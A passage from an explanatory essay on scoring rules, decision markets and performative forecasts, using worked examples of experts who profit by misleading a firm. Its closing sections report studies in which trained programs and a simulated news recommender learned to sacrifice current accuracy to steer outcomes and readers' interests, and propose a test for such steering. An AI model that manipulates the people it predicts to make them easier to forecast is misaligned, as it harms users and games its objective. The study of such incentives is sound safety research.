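Suppose a firm can carry out one of two projects. Project A succeeds with probability 0.6 and project B with probability 0.1, but only the expert knows this. The firm chooses the project with the higher forecast and scores the expert on that project alone.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Firm's choice | Expected score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
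| 0.60 | 0.10 | A | 0.76 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | B | 0.91 | 10% |

The expert does better by lying about A, because B is almost certain to fail and therefore easy to predict. Checking the expert's record would not reveal the lie, since the forecast for B is correct and the firm never finds out how A would have gone.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a firm always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule can guarantee that an expert's forecasts lead the firm to the action it would prefer if it knew the truth. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so the firm can use it without stating how much it values each one.

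Markets for forecasts have a similar problem. In a prediction market, traders take turns revising a public forecast, and each earns the amount by which their revision improves the forecast's score. In the decision markets that Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, the firm runs one prediction market for each action, takes the action with the best final forecast, and cancels the other markets.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of a profitable lie in such a market. A company will invest in either solar or wind power. The market currently gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. If the trader reports both beliefs honestly, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because the wind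 forecast has not improved. If the trader is honest about solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader earns an expected 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

### Choosing at random to keep experts honest

Chen and colleagues prove that every action must have some chance of being taken for a decision market to reward honesty the way a prediction market does. Experts have no reason to be accurate about an action the firm will never take. The firm also has to divide each score by the probability of the action it took, as in inverse probability weighting.

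Suppose the firm carries out the project with the higher forecast with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. For an honest expert, the expected score is

$$0.9\times\frac{0.76}{0.9}+0.1\times\frac{0.91}{0.1}=1.67.$$

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by changing which project the firm favours. Forecasting 0.05 for A now lowers the expected score to 1.37. Randomising without the division would not have been enough, because the expert would still score 0.86 on average by lying, compared with 0.78 by being honest.

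This lowers the chance of success from 60 to 55 per cent, because the firm sometimes carries out B despite knowing that A is better. The firm could reduce the chance of choosing B to one in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply the score for the forecast about B by 1,000. An honest expert would usually earn nothing for that forecast, and about 910 points on the rare occasions when the firm chose B. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities make rewards highly variable and expose the decision-maker to large losses in the worst case.

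Some organisations could not keep such a promise. A hospital can't commit to occasionally giving patients a treatment it believes is dangerous, and experts who doubt the commitment have no reason to forecast that treatment's results honestly.

Randomising is unnecessary if people can observe what an action would have achieved without taking it. An investor who ignores a share tip, for example, can still look up how the share performed. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows that in such cases an adviser who is paid the value that the recommended action would have produced does best by recommending honestly. In *Proxy Forecasting*, experts instead forecast a stand-in for the final outcome, so the firm can choose without randomising. The quality of the decision then depends on how closely the stand-in tracks what the firm wants.

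### Paying for the result

The firm can also give the expert a share of its profits. If success is worth a million francs and the expert receives 1 per cent, recommending A earns the expert an expected 6,000 francs and recommending B earns 1,000. The firm can then follow the recommendation every time.

A fixed share doesn't tell the firm how likely the project is to succeed. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, show that the firm can learn this by selling shares at rising prices. Suppose each share pays 1 if the recommended project succeeds, and m shares cost m²/2 in total. An expert who believes the chance of success is q expects a profit of

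$$mq-\frac{m^2}{2},$$

which is highest at m = q. The expert would buy 0.6 shares in A for an expected profit of 0.18, or 0.1 shares in B for an expected profit of 0.005. The expert therefore recommends A, and the number of shares bought reveals its chance of success. The payment avoids Othman and Sandholm's result because it is not symmetric, since it rewards success and not failure.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the firm can give the expert a strict incentive to recommend a good action and reveal its expected value, but not to reveal other details, such as the risk of bankruptcy. Any reward for predicting those details would encourage the expert to recommend actions with predictable results. For example, suppose the best action leads to one of ten equally likely outcomes and another action always leads to the same bad outcome. Under a quadratic score for the full forecast, an expert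 who forecasts honestly would earn 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

When the firm consults several experts, it also has to stop them from betting against its project, since an expert who profits from failure may give bad advice. In general, it must pay some experts whose information turns out to be useless, whereas a prediction market pays nothing to traders who leave the forecast unchanged.

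Hudson mainly objects that the firm has to put a value on every outcome. An expert paid according to an incomplete measure, such as jobs within 90 days, has no reason to consider anything the measure leaves out. The method can also fail if the action changes what the decision-maker values or reports. Paying the expert by an accuracy score means outcomes don't have to be valued to set the pay, but the decision-maker still has to choose among the forecasts.

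Even an honest expert can mislead a firm that asks about the wrong outcomes. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) describes a manager who may replace an old software system and values the results at 10 for exceeding the target, 9 for meeting it, 5 for a minor failure and 0 for a major one. The old system always has a minor failure, while the new one exceeds the target 45 per cent of the time and otherwise has a major failure. The old system is better, with an expected value of 5 against 4.5. But if the manager asks only about "failure" and treats both kinds as equally likely, the old system appears to be worth 2.5 and the new one about 5.9, so the manager chooses the new system.

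### Making experts compete

Hudson proposes asking at least two experts and subtracting the average of the others' accuracy scores from each expert's own. For each project, the firm uses the most favourable forecast it receives. Suppose two experts both know the true chances for projects A and B. If both are honest, the firm chooses A and each expert's final score is 0.76 − 0.76 = 0. Steering the firm to B would raise both accuracy scores to 0.91, but each final score would still be 0.

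If only one expert lies and forecasts 0.05 for A, the firm still chooses A because the other forecast is 0.6. The liar scores 0.46 − 0.76 = −0.30. If both lie, either can gain 0.30 by switching to the honest forecast, which makes the firm choose A. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no expert can gain by being the only one to change their forecasts, the firm takes its preferred action and the experts' forecasts for that action are honest. The result requires neither randomising nor a price for each outcome. However, the main proof assumes that all the experts know the true probabilities, whereas firms often consult several experts because each knows something different.

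### A forecast that changes its own event

A forecaster can gain from steering the outcome even when nobody uses the forecast to choose between actions. Suppose a newspaper publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and some readers withdraw their money in response. The actual probability becomes 0.3 + 0.5p, as in the earlier election example. Only a forecast of 60 per cent matches the actual probability, but that forecast does not get the best score.

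| Published forecast | Actual chance of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0.760 |
| 61% | 60.5% | 0.761 |
| 80% | 70% | 0.780 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.800 |

Raising the forecast from 60 to 61 per cent makes it wrong by half a percentage point, which lowers the score by only 0.000025 because the rule squares the error. It also makes the outcome slightly more predictable, which raises the score by about 0.001. In this example, each further increase up to 100 per cent also improves the score, so a newspaper that maximises its score predicts a run with certainty and raises the actual chance to 80 per cent. The distortion is smaller if readers respond less. If the actual chance were 0.48 + 0.2p, the best-scoring forecast would be about 63 per cent and the actual chance about 61 per cent.

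Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that, for any strictly proper scoring rule, outcomes can respond to the forecast in a way that makes the best-scoring forecast differ from the one that comes true. If this response is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the two forecasts almost never coincide, except possibly when the best-scoring forecast gives some outcome a probability of zero.

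There may also be several honest forecasts. In their version of the bank example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each come true. Under the quadratic score, 10 and 90 per cent both have an expected score of 0.91, so the newspaper has no scoring incentive to prefer the forecast under which the bank will probably survive.

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close as they like to the probability it causes, if they know a limit on the forecast's influence. But the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. An expert might earn millions of dollars when it is near two thirds but only a few cents when it is near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In simulations with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses,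 the average distance (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it caused was 0.10.

Repeated retraining avoids the problem here, because it leads to the stable forecast of 60 per cent. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a prediction market comes close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little influence on the price. Whether a trained system steers therefore depends on how it learns as well as how it is scored.

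### Whether trained systems learn to steer

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with small artificial tasks. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But forecasting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable in the next round. A program that does this makes a larger error now but has an easier task later.

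In another task, one action lowers the reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. The researchers set the program to maximise only the current reward, so it should never learn to take this action.

Programs trained with standard gradient methods almost always behaved as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the programs often learned to sacrifice current performance for an easier or more rewarding next round. The selection step kept copies that had done this because their earlier sacrifices improved their current results.

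Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action from experience, also failed in three of five runs without any such selection, taking the action that lowers its current reward about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The cause resembles confounding. A program that took the action in the last round usually takes it again, so the action tends to coincide with high rewards that the earlier choice produced.

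The researchers then simulated a news service. Showing readers an article increased their interest in similar ones, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate than ordinary training did, but it also caused larger changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Once accuracy exceeded 60 per cent, the changes were larger even when the two methods were equally accurate. The simulation shows that a training method can amplify such changes, but not how strongly real readers react, because Krueger and colleagues built the readers' reactions into it.

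They also tried moving each program to a different copy of the task every round, so that another program would benefit from its sacrifice. This largely removed the behaviour in the small tasks but did not work well in the news simulation. In Hudson's experiments, also in a toy environment, training models to compete on accuracy improved both their forecasts and the decision-maker's results. This training also removed manipulation the models had already learned, and did so faster and more completely than taking away the reward for it.

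The browser experiment with Google's results showed that changing the order of results changes what people click, but it did not test whether Google's training had favoured rankings because they made users more predictable. To test that, a company could randomly assign users to two versions of a recommender, only one of which is trained on how users behave after its earlier recommendations. If the version with this training changed users' interests more than the other did at the same level of accuracy, that would be evidence that it had learned to steer them.
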